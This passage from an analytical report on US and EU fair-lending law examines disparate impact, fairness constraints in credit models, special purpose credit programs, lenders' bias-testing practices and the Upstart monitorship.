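A duty to search would also require courts to decide how good an alternative must be. Some decisions in employment cases require it to be "equally effective". HUD rejected that standard for housing because many housing practices are hard to measure. In the Honda and Toyota cases, the Bureau proposed alternatives that would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue, which suggests that regulators were once willing to make lenders give up some income. No federal rule sets the percentage of profit a lender must give up. In the earlier four-band example, reaching a four-fifths ratio costs the lender 7 percent of its profit, which would fail a strict test of equal effectiveness but might pass one that tolerates some cost.

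A better model may exist but be impossible to find, and the random searches by Laufer and colleagues had mixed results. Black and colleagues accept that a search may fail and that an already accurate model leaves less room for improvement, but they ask only for a reasonable search. They cite Upstart, an online lender. In their account, an independent monitor looked for alternatives to Upstart's model and found models with smaller disparities and comparable performance, even though it explored only some of the possible changes.

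Lenders could also avoid the duty by defining performance so narrowly that no alternative qualifies. A lender might insist that a new model match the old one on accuracy, profit and several kinds of error at once. Black and colleagues would require the lender to justify its definition, but that requirement would draw judges into detailed disputes about how to run a lending business.

Searching for a fairer model can create evidence against a lender. If the lender finds one and rejects it, a plaintiff can use that decision to show that the lender knew of an alternative. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets lenders keep some self-tests confidential, but Regulation B limits this privilege to tests that produce new information, such as sending trained testers to pose as applicants. Statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify, which gives lenders a reason not to search. A legal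 duty to search would weaken that reason, because failing to search would carry its own risk.

The FTC's objection to racial balancing also applies here, since a lender that chooses between models by their effect on racial groups is taking race into account. Whether that is unlawful depends on the rules on disparate treatment. If the Bureau is right about the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, plaintiffs also have no federal disparate-impact claim through which to enforce the proposed duty for loans other than mortgages.

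### Whether equal approval rates would defeat a claim

A lender that approves every group at the same rate would have a strong defense against a claim about its overall approvals, because the plaintiff could not show the usual disparity. That defense might not work if one part of the process excludes a group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), an employment case, 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of White candidates passed a written test. Choosing from those who passed, the employer promoted 23 percent of all Black candidates and 14 percent of all White candidates. The Supreme Court still allowed the people who had failed the test to sue, because the law protected each person's opportunity and not only the group's total.

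Courts might not apply *Teal* to credit, because the decision relied on the wording of employment law. If they did, a lender could not excuse a rule that automatically refuses applicants without justification, like Earnest's immigration rule, by approving more people from the same group elsewhere. The argument would be harder to use against a model that combines all its inputs into one score, because no separate step would exclude anyone.

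A lender with equal approval rates could still face other claims. Equal approvals would not have helped Ally, Honda or Toyota, whose cases concerned interest rates. They also would not protect a mortgage lender that approved each group at the same rate across a city but refused everyone in one Black district. Under the New Jersey rule, as the Mortgage Bankers Association describes it, a plaintiff might use census figures to argue that a practice excludes people who never applied.

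Under *Inclusive Communities*, a lender can defend unequal approval rates if its policies did not cause the gap or if the gap follows from a justified measure of risk. For most lenders, equal approval rates would probably be a weaker defense than evidence that the model predicts repayment accurately for each group, combined with a record of the alternatives they tested. If a lender equalized rates by setting a separate cutoff for each group, applicants refused under the stricter cutoff could sue it for disparate treatment.

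## Whether equalizing outcomes is itself unlawful discrimination

Under US law, a lender that sets a different approval cutoff for each race or sex is probably committing disparate treatment, even if it aims to close a gap between groups. The legal risk is lower when race plays a less direct role in individual decisions, and lowest when a lender uses race only to compare finished group-blind models. No court appears to have ruled on a fairness constraint in a credit model, so lawyers argue mostly from employment and education cases. Congress wrote one exception for group-conscious lending into the credit statute, but since July 2026 federal rules have barred for-profit lenders from using it for programs based on race or sex.

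### What the statutes forbid

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects "any applicant" from discrimination, and the Fair Housing Act protects "any person", so a White man can sue under either. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), an employment case, the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not need stronger evidence than anyone else to prove discrimination. The housing act covers disability and having children but not age.

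Good intentions are a weak defense against a discrimination claim. In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that a benign motive does not turn an openly sex-based policy into a neutral one.

Lenders are also subject to Section 1981, a civil rights law from 1866 that gives everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race. It applies to private companies and does not cap damages, but it does not cover sex. In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), a federal appeals court found that a venture capital fund had probably violated Section 1981 by running a grant contest only for businesses owned by Black women. A loan is a contract, so a White applicant could bring a similar claim against a lender that used a stricter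 cutoff for White people.

One test that separates the methods fairly well is whether the decision would change if the applicant's race were different and every other input stayed the same. The Supreme Court used this kind of reasoning about sex in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), another employment case. If the decision would change, the applicant has a direct claim of disparate treatment. Otherwise, the applicant has to attack the lender's reasons for adopting the model.

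| How the lender uses race | Can changing only the applicant's race change the decision? | Main argument in the lender's favor |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs | Yes | It is a remedy for the lender's own past discrimination |
| Input to the model | Yes | It makes risk estimates more accurate |
| Training objective only | No | The finished model applies one rule to everyone |
| Choice among finished blind models | No | The lender also built each model without using race |

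### Why the leading cases apply only by analogy

New Haven gave promotion exams to 118 firefighters, then threw out the results because they would have left no Black candidate eligible for the posts then open and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had done well. The city would have had a defense if it had "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact, but the Court found that it did not.

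*Ricci* interprets Title VII, the employment statute, which expressly forbids both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The Court was deciding what an employer may do when avoiding one might mean committing the other. Judges often apply Title VII's tests in credit cases, but the credit act may differ on this point. If the CFPB is right that the act contains no disparate-impact liability, a car lender cannot defend a race-conscious decision by saying it feared such liability under that act. A mortgage lender could still raise that defense under the Fair Housing Act. The 2026 rule therefore weakens both a lender's legal reason for adopting an equal-outcome constraint and one of its defenses if it is sued for doing so.

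*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) is even further from lending. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had used race as one factor in admissions. The Supreme Court held both programs unlawful, partly because places are limited, so favoring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. The Court also repeated that racial balancing for its own sake is unconstitutional. Demographic parity, which aims for equal approval rates, looks a lot like racial balancing.

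But the constitutional guarantee of equal protection restrains governments. The Court applied it to Harvard, a private university, through Title VI, a statute covering organizations that receive federal money. Title VI excludes federal insurance and guarantees, so federal deposit insurance alone does not bring a bank under it. For a private lender, the Harvard decision mainly suggests how the present Court might read other civil rights laws.

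The CFPB relies on both cases in explaining the 2026 rule. It quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, where he argued that disparate-impact law pushes employers to make decisions because of their racial results, and says that lenders face the same pressure. Opponents of the rule answered that *Students for Fair Admissions* was about admissions and that credit is not zero-sum. They have a point, since a lender can approve more Black applicants without refusing anyone else. However, a White applicant who is refused with the same score as an approved Black applicant still has a complaint, even if the lender could have funded both loans.

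The Constitution would apply more directly if a government made lenders equalize outcomes. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes this argument as part of its case against New Jersey's disparate-impact rule. It also objects to a line in the rule, quoted by Romero, under which an interest in increasing access for underrepresented groups can be enough to justify a challenged practice. A state can excuse such a practice under its own law, but not under the federal statutes.

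### Separate cutoffs by race or sex

Separate cutoffs are the easiest method to challenge, because the lender's own rules are the evidence. Suppose the lender in the four-band example reaches parity by raising approvals in group B. It lends to everyone in B's 75 percent band and refuses the 200 people in A's 75 percent band. If it cuts approvals in A instead, it refuses 300 people in A's 85 percent band and lends to the 200 people in B's. Each refused applicant in these bands could point to people in the other group who got loans at the same predicted risk, so the lender could not explain the difference by creditworthiness.

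Since 1991, Title VII has specifically barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs based on race or sex. The credit and housing statutes have no such clause, but their general bans on discrimination already seem to cover these practices.

The main reply is that the law sometimes permits group preferences as a remedy. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers, in a trade that had long excluded them. Jason Bent, in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), argues from *Weber* and related cases that some race-aware fairness methods could survive a challenge under Title VII, even after *Ricci*. The argument is untested in credit. One difficulty is that Congress gave credit its own exception for special programs, which suggests it did not mean for courts to add a broader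 one.

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang take a narrower approach in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020). They expect courts to treat many fairness methods as racial preferences and think the university admissions cases offer little support. They prefer the government-contracting cases, which allow an agency to use race to remedy discrimination it took part in, if it has evidence of that discrimination and fits the remedy to the harm. *Students for Fair Admissions* left room for such remedies.

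On this view, a lender with documented redlining in its past would have a better argument than one that had only noticed a gap. But it would have to estimate how much of the gap its own conduct had caused, which would rarely be all of it, so the reasoning would not support full parity. At the lender audited by Coots and colleagues, it would not obviously support raising approval rates for Black applicants, because the lender had underestimated their risk.

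Using estimated race instead of actual race would not reduce the lender's legal risk much. A lender that assigns cutoffs by BISG is still sorting people by surname and address because those reveal race. The 2026 rule still treats such intentional proxies as discrimination. Errors in the estimates would give some White applicants the easier cutoff, but that would not change the lender's purpose.

Age is a partial exception. The credit act lets a lender count an elderly applicant's age in the applicant's favor, and Regulation B defines elderly as 62 or older. A lender could therefore use an easier cutoff for those applicants. The exception would not cover an easier cutoff for people under 25, the group that Kozodoi and colleagues studied.

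### Race or sex as a model input

A group-aware model does not necessarily equalize outcomes. In the audit by Coots and colleagues, adding race and sex corrected the risk estimates but would have lowered approvals for Black applicants. Group-aware models raise the same legal problem as separate cutoffs, because two applicants who differ only in race can get different decisions.

Regulation B's commentary on statistical credit scoring allows age as a predictive variable, provided that it does not count against the elderly, but prohibits the others: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." The CFPB kept this sentence in 2026.

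In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a defense similar to one a lender might raise, that it uses sex only because sex predicts repayment. The department had required women to pay about 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court accepted the statistic but held that Title VII protects individuals, and many women do not live longer than the average man. The same reasoning would apply to a man who repays his loans but pays a higher interest rate because other men default.

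Deborah Hellman disputes part of this in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), arguing that using race inside an algorithm to make its predictions more accurate can sometimes be lawful. She distinguishes between a model that raises or lowers a score because of race and one that uses race to set how much weight another fact gets. For example, a missed rent payment might predict default well in one group and poorly in another. A model given the applicant's group could give the payment less weight for the second group.

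Hellman's distinction would help with the errors a single model makes when it applies one group's patterns to another. But changing only the applicant's race could still change the decision, and the sentence in Regulation B makes no exception for how a variable enters the formula. A lender that relied on her argument would be asking a court to set aside the regulation.

Some criticisms of excluding race from credit models are arguments for changing the law. Talia Gillis's *The Input Fallacy* (2022) uses simulations based on mortgage data to show that other inputs can reveal race and that leaving it out does not reliably reduce disparities. Gillis would have regulators examine the outcomes of a lender's pricing instead of its inputs. Coots and colleagues add that when Congress passed the lending statutes, it was mainly worried about the discretion of loan officers. Hiding race from a prejudiced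 officer is a sensible precaution, but hiding it from a statistical model can make the estimates worse.

### Race used only in the training objective

The law is much less settled when a lender uses race to fit a model but leaves it out when scoring applicants. Changing an applicant's race would then not change the decision, so a plaintiff would have to show that the lender designed the model to favor one race over another.

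Discriminatory intent may not be difficult to prove. The software would contain a term that penalizes unequal approval rates by race, and the lender's records would show how strict a limit it chose. If courts apply the *Feeney* standard, the plaintiff must show that the lender acted because of the effect on a group, and could argue that the lender's whole purpose was to move approvals from White to Black applicants.

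The CFPB commentary on proxies strengthens this argument because it covers intent to advantage people as well as intent to disadvantage them. If a constrained model adds points for living in certain ZIP codes that have nothing to do with repayment but indicate which applicants are likely to be Black, a White applicant from another ZIP code could call them a proxy that the lender designed to help Black applicants. In July 2025 the Justice Department took a similar position on organizations that receive federal money, warning them in guidance against choosing places or other neutral criteria because of the racial makeup of the people those criteria would select.

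Pauline Kim defends many uses of race in model design in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She thinks scholars such as Bent concede too much when they start by treating these uses as affirmative action, because that assumes the lender has discriminated and needs a justification. A developer makes many choices when building a model, such as which outcome to predict and which data to use, and can consider race in some of them without treating anyone worse because of race. If a developer finds that an input misjudges Black applicants and removes it, White applicants lose only an advantage that came from the error.

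Kim's argument is a stronger defense of some constraints than of others. A penalty that stops a model from giving ZIP code extra weight as a proxy for race would remove a racial distinction, but one that equalizes approval rates regardless of the groups' actual repayment rates would go beyond correcting errors. In the four-band example, a group-blind model with no proxies could reach parity only by refusing the 85 percent band and lending to the 75 percent band. The 500 people it refused would include members of both groups, and the lender would have no credit-related reason to give them, even though the credit act entitles refused applicants to a statement of the specific reasons.

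The closest rulings concern public schools. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia replaced its entrance exam with a policy that reserved places for the best students at each middle school in its area. Officials wanted a more diverse student body, and under the new policy the share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73 to 54 percent. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the policy because it treated applicants alike and the officials had not intended to harm Asian Americans. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, with two justices dissenting.

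A lender could say that its model does much the same. The analogy is imperfect because the school's officials did not write racial targets into the policy, whereas a parity constraint includes a racial target. The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case does not mean it agreed with the result.

Another open question is whether training a model with race data counts as using race to evaluate an applicant. Under Regulation B, a lender evaluating creditworthiness may not consider information that it is barred from obtaining or may use only for a self-test. A lender could argue that it evaluates each applicant with a finished model that does not take race as an input. A plaintiff could answer that race data helped set every weight in that model. The CFPB did not address the question in its 2026 rule.

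### Race used only to choose among finished models

The safest method, apart from ignoring disparities, is to build several group-blind models in the ordinary way and choose one that performs well and has a smaller gap between groups. An applicant's race does not affect the score, and the fitting process does not favor models that infer it.

*Ricci* itself offers some support, because the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven's mistake was to discard results after particular people had earned promotions. A lender that compares models on past data and adopts one for future applicants is in a better position than one that scores current applicants and then rescores them because of the racial totals.

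An older employment case, *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999), is even closer. A New York county gave police candidates an exam with 25 sections and then scored only nine of them. It chose the nine because together they predicted job performance and reduced the disadvantage to Black candidates. Unsuccessful candidates sued, and a federal appeals court ruled against them. The county had considered race in designing the exam, but it scored everyone the same way.

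The case for liability is that choosing a model for its racial results is still a choice based on race. Suppose two models each approve 1,100 of the 2,000 applicants in the example and are equally profitable. One approves 700 people in A and 400 in B, and the other approves 670 and 430. If the lender picks the second to narrow the gap, at least 30 people in A are denied loans they would have received under the first. The law firm Venable warns of "reverse discrimination" suits in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It expects some lenders to cut back their searches for less discriminatory models to avoid creating evidence for such claims.

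Those 30 people would have difficulty proving discrimination. They could not show that they would have been approved if they had been in B, and they had no right to be judged by the first model. Also, if choosing a less discriminatory alternative were unlawful, mortgage lenders could not comply with the Fair Housing Act as the Supreme Court has interpreted it. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court said that awareness of race does not by itself invalidate an effort to solve such problems by race-neutral means. A different majority of justices might resolve the conflict by abandoning disparate impact, but until then the lender has the stronger argument.

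Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to check their own results. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency signaled that they can. But in the rule's text, the CFPB declined to add the clarification, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. It also listed fair lending analysis among the practices that disparate-impact liability compels, in a passage about the constitutional dangers of racial balancing. The passage links studying outcomes to treating similar people differently by race but does not explain how one leads to the other. A lender that only studies its outcomes, or chooses among race-blind models, can say that it has not treated similar people differently by race.

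### Special purpose credit programs

In 1976, Congress provided a more direct route, the special purpose credit program. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender does not discriminate by refusing someone credit that it offers through such a program. Government programs and nonprofit lenders have their own versions of the exception. A for-profit lender's program must meet "special social needs" and follow standards that the regulator sets.

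Until 2026, those standards let a bank open a program to a single race or sex. The bank needed a written plan identifying a group of people who probably would not get such credit under its usual lending standards, or would get it on worse terms. In the four-band example, the lender could have equalized approval rates by offering a program to people in B's 75 percent band, at the usual cost of 750 in profit, without rejecting anyone in A who would otherwise have been approved. A program could not have reached parity by cutting A's approvals, because the exception covers only the extra credit a program offers.

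The CFPB's 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for a special purpose credit program. They can still use religion, marital status, age or income from public assistance, but for each borrower they need evidence that this characteristic would keep the borrower from getting the credit without the program. Financial Services Perspectives points out that the rule also removed "less favorable terms" as a reason for a program, so lenders can no longer use one to offer cheaper loans to a group that already qualifies for credit but pays too much.

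Consumer groups told the CFPB that no lender could meet the new conditions. To run a program for unmarried people, for example, a bank would have to explain that it would otherwise refuse them because they are unmarried, which would be admitting to illegal discrimination. The CFPB answered that a lender who wants an exemption from the act's central ban should have to explain why the characteristic itself makes credit unavailable. If the cause is something else, such as a thin credit file, the lender can base its program on that. This is reasonable for thin files, but a lender that wants to use one of the characteristics still allowed would still have to admit to illegal discrimination.

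The two sides also disagree about what Congress meant. The CFPB relied on a 1976 statement that the exception was for people who "would effectively be denied credit" without it, and found no evidence that people in any market today cannot get credit because of race or sex. Opponents replied that the congressional reports discussed these programs under the heading of affirmative action, and that a regulator with power to set standards cannot use that power to abolish what Congress allowed. They also called the agency inconsistent because it had dismissed the same kind of legislative history when arguing against disparate impact. The agency answered that legislative history can properly guide the reading of "special social needs" because the phrase is open-ended, but is not needed to interpret the ban on discrimination, which is clear.

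The National Consumer Law Center helps represent the plaintiffs in the October lawsuit that Rouzer describes. It says in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programs for historically underserved groups. To restore the old programs, the plaintiffs would have to defeat other conditions in the rule as well as its ban on using race and sex. The CFPB wrote those conditions to stand separately, so if a court struck down only the ban, a bank running a race-based program would still need evidence that each borrower would otherwise be refused because of race.

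Regulators have also withdrawn their earlier encouragement of special purpose credit programs. In 2022, eight federal agencies issued a joint statement in favor of these programs. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that seven have rescinded it and the Federal Reserve has withdrawn it separately. In June 2026, the CFPB revoked its own guidance on how to set up a program, as reported in PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

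Even a program that met every condition would be exempt only from the credit act, because the Fair Housing Act and Section 1981 have no matching exception. In October 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development wrote to the chief executive of Wells Fargo about the bank's efforts to increase Black homeownership. According to WSOC TV's *Wells Fargo faces federal probe over programs to boost Black homeownership* (2026), the department is examining whether the bank broke fair lending laws by favoring Black or other minority homeowners. An investigation does not establish a violation, but a mortgage lender can now attract federal attention for programs that regulators were recommending four years earlier.

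The rule makes few changes for programs run by nonprofits or authorized by federal or state law. The official commentary treats a program under a court or agency order as authorized by law, so a lender that settles a redlining case might still be able to offer special loans as part of the remedy. The CFPB also confirmed that lenders can aim programs at particular places or income levels without relying on the exception, as long as people of every race can apply and the criteria are not a proxy or pretext for race.

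A program for a neglected district is the most direct answer to geographic redlining, and it reaches people whom a citywide parity constraint could miss. The condition about proxies still leaves some doubt about whether such a program is lawful. A lender that chose a district because it had made few loans there would face less legal risk than one that chose it because most residents were Black.

### European law

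European law resembles US law on the use of sex to predict risk. An EU directive on equal treatment had let countries allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if statistics showed that their risks differed. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court of Justice struck down that exemption, effective December 21, 2012, reasoning that an exemption with no end date would defeat the directive's goal of equal treatment. The ruling concerned insurance, but the directive also covers other services available to the public, so a lender that priced loans by sex would face the same objection.

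EU law is more open to group-conscious remedies. Its directives on race and sex let member states adopt measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to either. This permission applies to governments, so a private lender would still need support in national law to use separate cutoffs.

Without data on race, US lenders mostly check for bias by estimating each applicant's race. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. It classes models that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk and lets their developers process sensitive data, including racial or ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The developer has to show that other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough, and has to delete the sensitive data once the bias is corrected. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so developers can use them to check for bias under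 the ordinary data protection rules.

The AI Act's permission covers the use of data but not the lawfulness of any correction, so a developer could measure a racial gap under the act and still break equality law in closing it. The act originally set August 2, 2026, as the start date for these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for credit models to December 2, 2027, at the latest, and extending the permission to more kinds of AI system. A lender should check the amended text before relying on either date.

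## What lenders do in practice

US lenders that test their credit models for discrimination mostly look for a similar model with a smaller gap between groups. Industry interviews and the public record on the online lender Upstart contain no clear example of a lender that requires equal approval rates. Lenders usually give up little predictive performance to narrow a gap, and some give up none. Nearly all of this evidence dates from before federal agencies stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules.

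### Who took part in the interviews

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on fair lending or related problems. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 worked for third parties such as vendors, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. The researchers approached more than 100 people, starting with their own professional contacts and then following referrals. Those who agreed came from dozens of organizations and spoke anonymously for up to an hour.

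Interviews like these can establish that a practice exists and why people think their employers adopted it, but not how common it is, especially since nobody from a smaller lender or a state regulator took part. People from lenders with weak programs may also have been less willing to talk, and those who did talk had legal reasons to be careful. The study includes no loan data, so it can't show whether any of the practices changed who got credit.

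### What lenders test

Every participant who worked for a lender covered by fair lending law described a team responsible for compliance. The team typically ranks models by how directly they affect customers and looks most closely at those that approve or price loans. It first reviews the inputs, which some lenders sort into a green list of inputs clearly connected to credit, a yellow list of those that need more analysis, and a red list of those that are banned. For the riskiest models, the team also compares results across groups, often using the adverse impact ratio. Most of this testing covers only race and sex. One engineer said firms had little interest in testing for other characteristics because regulators were satisfied without it.

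Some lenders use tests that could miss redlining. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one institution compares a model's predicted default rate for each racial group with the group's past default rate, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between groups. The bank in the earlier example that scored applicants by neighborhood alone would pass this test.

Another lender often skips statistical testing when a model uses ordinary credit data, partly because its staff are not sure what they would change. That is a weak reason, because Laufer and colleagues found that two models with the same inputs can have different approval gaps.

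### Removing one input at a time

When a test shows a disparity, most of the lenders described in the study look for a less discriminatory alternative by removing one input, retraining the model and checking the result. They then put that input back and repeat the process with the next one. This works best for a simple model with a few inputs that each contribute something distinct.

Removing one input at a time works poorly when several inputs carry the same information. Suppose a model uses both an applicant's ZIP code and the location of the applicant's bank branch. If the lender removes either one, the retrained model can rely more on the other, and the gap may hardly change. Removing both might narrow the gap, but a lender who removes only one input at a time never tests that. For a model with 100 inputs, this method produces 100 candidates, but there are 4,950 pairs of inputs to remove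 and more than 10³⁰ possible combinations.

A few participants described much broader searches. Their firms build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings, then choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 or 2 percent of the best. One engineer, whose firm used adversarial networks (a technique related to adversarial debiasing), said they had far more effect than removing single inputs. The study gives no figures to verify this.

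### How much performance lenders will give up

Fair lending teams can recommend a model, but business executives usually decide whether to use it. An executive may reject a less discriminatory model as too expensive and accept the legal risk of keeping the old one. Executives also tend to decide how much performance a model can lose and still count as an alternative, and they rarely have a fixed rule for this.

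Some firms allow no loss of accuracy. One participant described modelers who rejected alternatives because the AUC changed by 0.000001. Another described modelers who would reject an alternative with a KS of 0.49 when the original model's KS was 0.50, although other firms tolerate a 2 percent loss. KS is the largest difference, across all scores, between the share of defaulters and the share of repayers who fall below a given score.

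Several participants thought it inconsistent that a lender might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before rebuilding it, yet refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a racial gap. The comparison has some merit, but a lender may tolerate the gradual decline only because rebuilding a model is expensive. A small loss on a statistical measure can also mean a large loss of profit, as in the experiments by Kozodoi and colleagues. Stating the tolerance in dollars would address this problem, and some firms in the interview study do forecast how much money they would lose.

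### Keeping race data from the people who build models

At many lenders, the people who build credit models can't see applicants' actual or estimated race. A separate team holds that data and runs the tests. Black and colleagues report that lenders separate the teams to avoid disparate treatment, since a modeler without racial data can't put race into a model. Participants said regulators had generally accepted the arrangement.

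Separating modelers from the testing team makes disparities harder to fix. Some modelers aren't allowed to see the test results, so the testing team can tell them to change a model but not what is wrong with it. They make a change and send the model back to be tested again. One participant said a lender would need two complete modeling teams to make this work. An engineer who wanted to address fairness while building the model said they left the company partly because of the lack of progress.

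A few lenders have loosened the separation between building models and testing them for disparities. At some, the same team does both, but it finishes its best-performing model before it starts testing. Another lender gives its modelers an automatic tool that estimates a model's disparity without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who made 150 small changes and checked the estimate after each one could work out which inputs correlate with race.

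The separation also rules out most constraint methods, because modelers would need to know past borrowers' race to apply them. Many lenders' lawyers regard this use of race as disparate treatment, although legal scholars dispute that view. Black and colleagues also disagree with the lawyers, but they found that many of these methods went unused because of the perceived risk. However, one firm's lawyers approved a search that used demographic data only to measure models after training, which is close to the safest approach in the previous section.

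### Why examinations mattered more than lawsuits

Participants said regulators' examinations influenced their work more than private lawsuits did. An examiner can review a lender's models whether or not anyone has complained. A lawyer whose institution went through frequent examinations said the institution searched for alternatives and documented the searches more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of being sued. Another participant, who knew the insurance industry, had not seen regular bias testing there and thought insurers would not do it unless required.

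Regulators were often vague about what they expected, and lenders responded in different ways. When the CFPB published a paper on estimating race with BISG in 2014, many lenders adopted the method. The agency gave no comparable guidance on how much performance a lender should give up. Some firms used this freedom to try better searches for alternative models. Others focused on documents that would satisfy an examiner, such as a memo listing a model's inputs, its test results and the reasons for rejecting any alternatives. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator told Black and colleagues that many institutions wanted a "credible performance" of a search. Lenders therefore tested their models under pressure from examiners but did not necessarily use what they found.

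### How an outside monitor tested Upstart

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. In February 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, argued that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly served Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020, Upstart, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax to monitor the model. *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) is the last of the firm's four public reports.

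Before the testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' incomes. It had also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80 percent of students belonged to one minority group had the same average as other colleges. The monitor tested only the revised model, so it could not say whether these changes had helped.

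Relman Colfax and its technical partners examined applications from the first quarter of 2021. They estimated race with BISG and sex from first names, and compared applicants aged 62 or older with younger ones. They searched for a fairer model if any group's adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter standard than the four-fifths convention. Only Black applicants' ratio was below 0.90, though women were also approved less often than men. Hispanic, Asian and older applicants were approved more often than their comparison groups. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold for further review.

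A year later, the ratio for Black applicants was still below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact ratios as confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far below 0.90 it was. The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, but its method could not detect proxies that the model formed by combining inputs.

### The alternative models and their cost

To find an alternative, the monitor tried many combinations of Upstart's existing inputs and adjusted the settings that control how the model learns. It would not recommend a model that created a sizable new disparity for another group. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4, with the model Upstart was using.

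| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | +4.8 points | +15.3 points |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | At least 0.90 |
| Number of applicants accepting loans | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |
| Annual return for investors | −0.45 percentage points | −1.27 percentage points |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, because more people would have taken out loans. The banks and investors Upstart depends on for funding would have borne the direct losses, but they could withdraw that funding if returns disappointed them. Neither model was built to equalize approval rates, so these figures are not estimates of the cost of doing so.

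The profit estimates may exaggerate the losses because they treat the predictions of Upstart's existing model as correct. If that model predicts that a loan will go bad, the estimates count it as bad, even if the borrower would have repaid. The monitor found that all three models overestimated defaults. On a separate test, Model 2 identified defaulters as well as Upstart's model did.

The monitor also checked whether a small loss of accuracy would persist. It trained a simpler version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simpler model's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points higher, and the alternative did better in two of five subsets. This supports the monitor's view that small differences in testing may not matter later. But the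 monitor had chosen the alternative's inputs using data that included the 2019 loans, so the test was not fully independent. The test also covered only approved borrowers, as most research on repayment does.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced its own model before the analysis was finished, so Model 2 was never used. The case shows that a careful search can find a plausible alternative to a sophisticated lender's model, but not how adopting it would have affected borrowers or profits. It also can't show how often such alternatives exist, because it concerns only one company, which agreed to outside testing after public criticism.

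### Why Upstart and the monitor disagreed

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative model could be and still meet the company's business needs. A model's error varies from one set of loans to another, and the monitor estimated the standard error of the existing model's average error at 10 points. It considered an alternative comparable if its average error was no more than 10 points worse, because Upstart already accepted that much uncertainty when it put a model into use. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

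Upstart compared the two models on the same loans and measured the difference directly, which can lead to a different conclusion from the monitor's. Suppose the existing model has errors of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five sets of loans, while the alternative has errors of 85, 95, 105, 115 and 125. The monitor would call the models comparable because their averages, 100 and 105, differ by less than the standard error of the first average, which is about 7. Upstart would point out that the alternative was 5 points worse on every set.

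Upstart's comparison is the better way to tell which model is more accurate, because it removes the variation caused by some sets of loans being harder to predict than others. But it doesn't show whether the difference matters to the business. The monitor's standard has a similar weakness, because its tolerance depends on how precisely the lender measures its error. With 15 sets of loans instead of five, the tolerance would have shrunk to about 5 points, even though a given loss of accuracy would cost Upstart just as much. Model 2 would still have passed, but only narrowly.

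Upstart argued that its business depends on accuracy more than an ordinary bank's does, because its investors are sensitive to errors in predicted repayments. Its practice gives this argument some support. Upstart typically replaced a model only if the new one reduced the error by at least 1 point, so it evidently considered some differences much smaller than 4.8 points worth an update. However, Relman Colfax reports that some lenders tolerate larger losses in accuracy than it recommended for Upstart, such as a 5 percent fall in KS.

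Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, never agreed. Relman Colfax acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart, but warned that lenders will rarely adopt a fairer model if they require it to match the measured performance of their existing one. A lender has usually chosen its existing model because it scores best on the lender's preferred measure, so an alternative is likely to score at least slightly worse. The monitor wrote that even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing" under such a rule.

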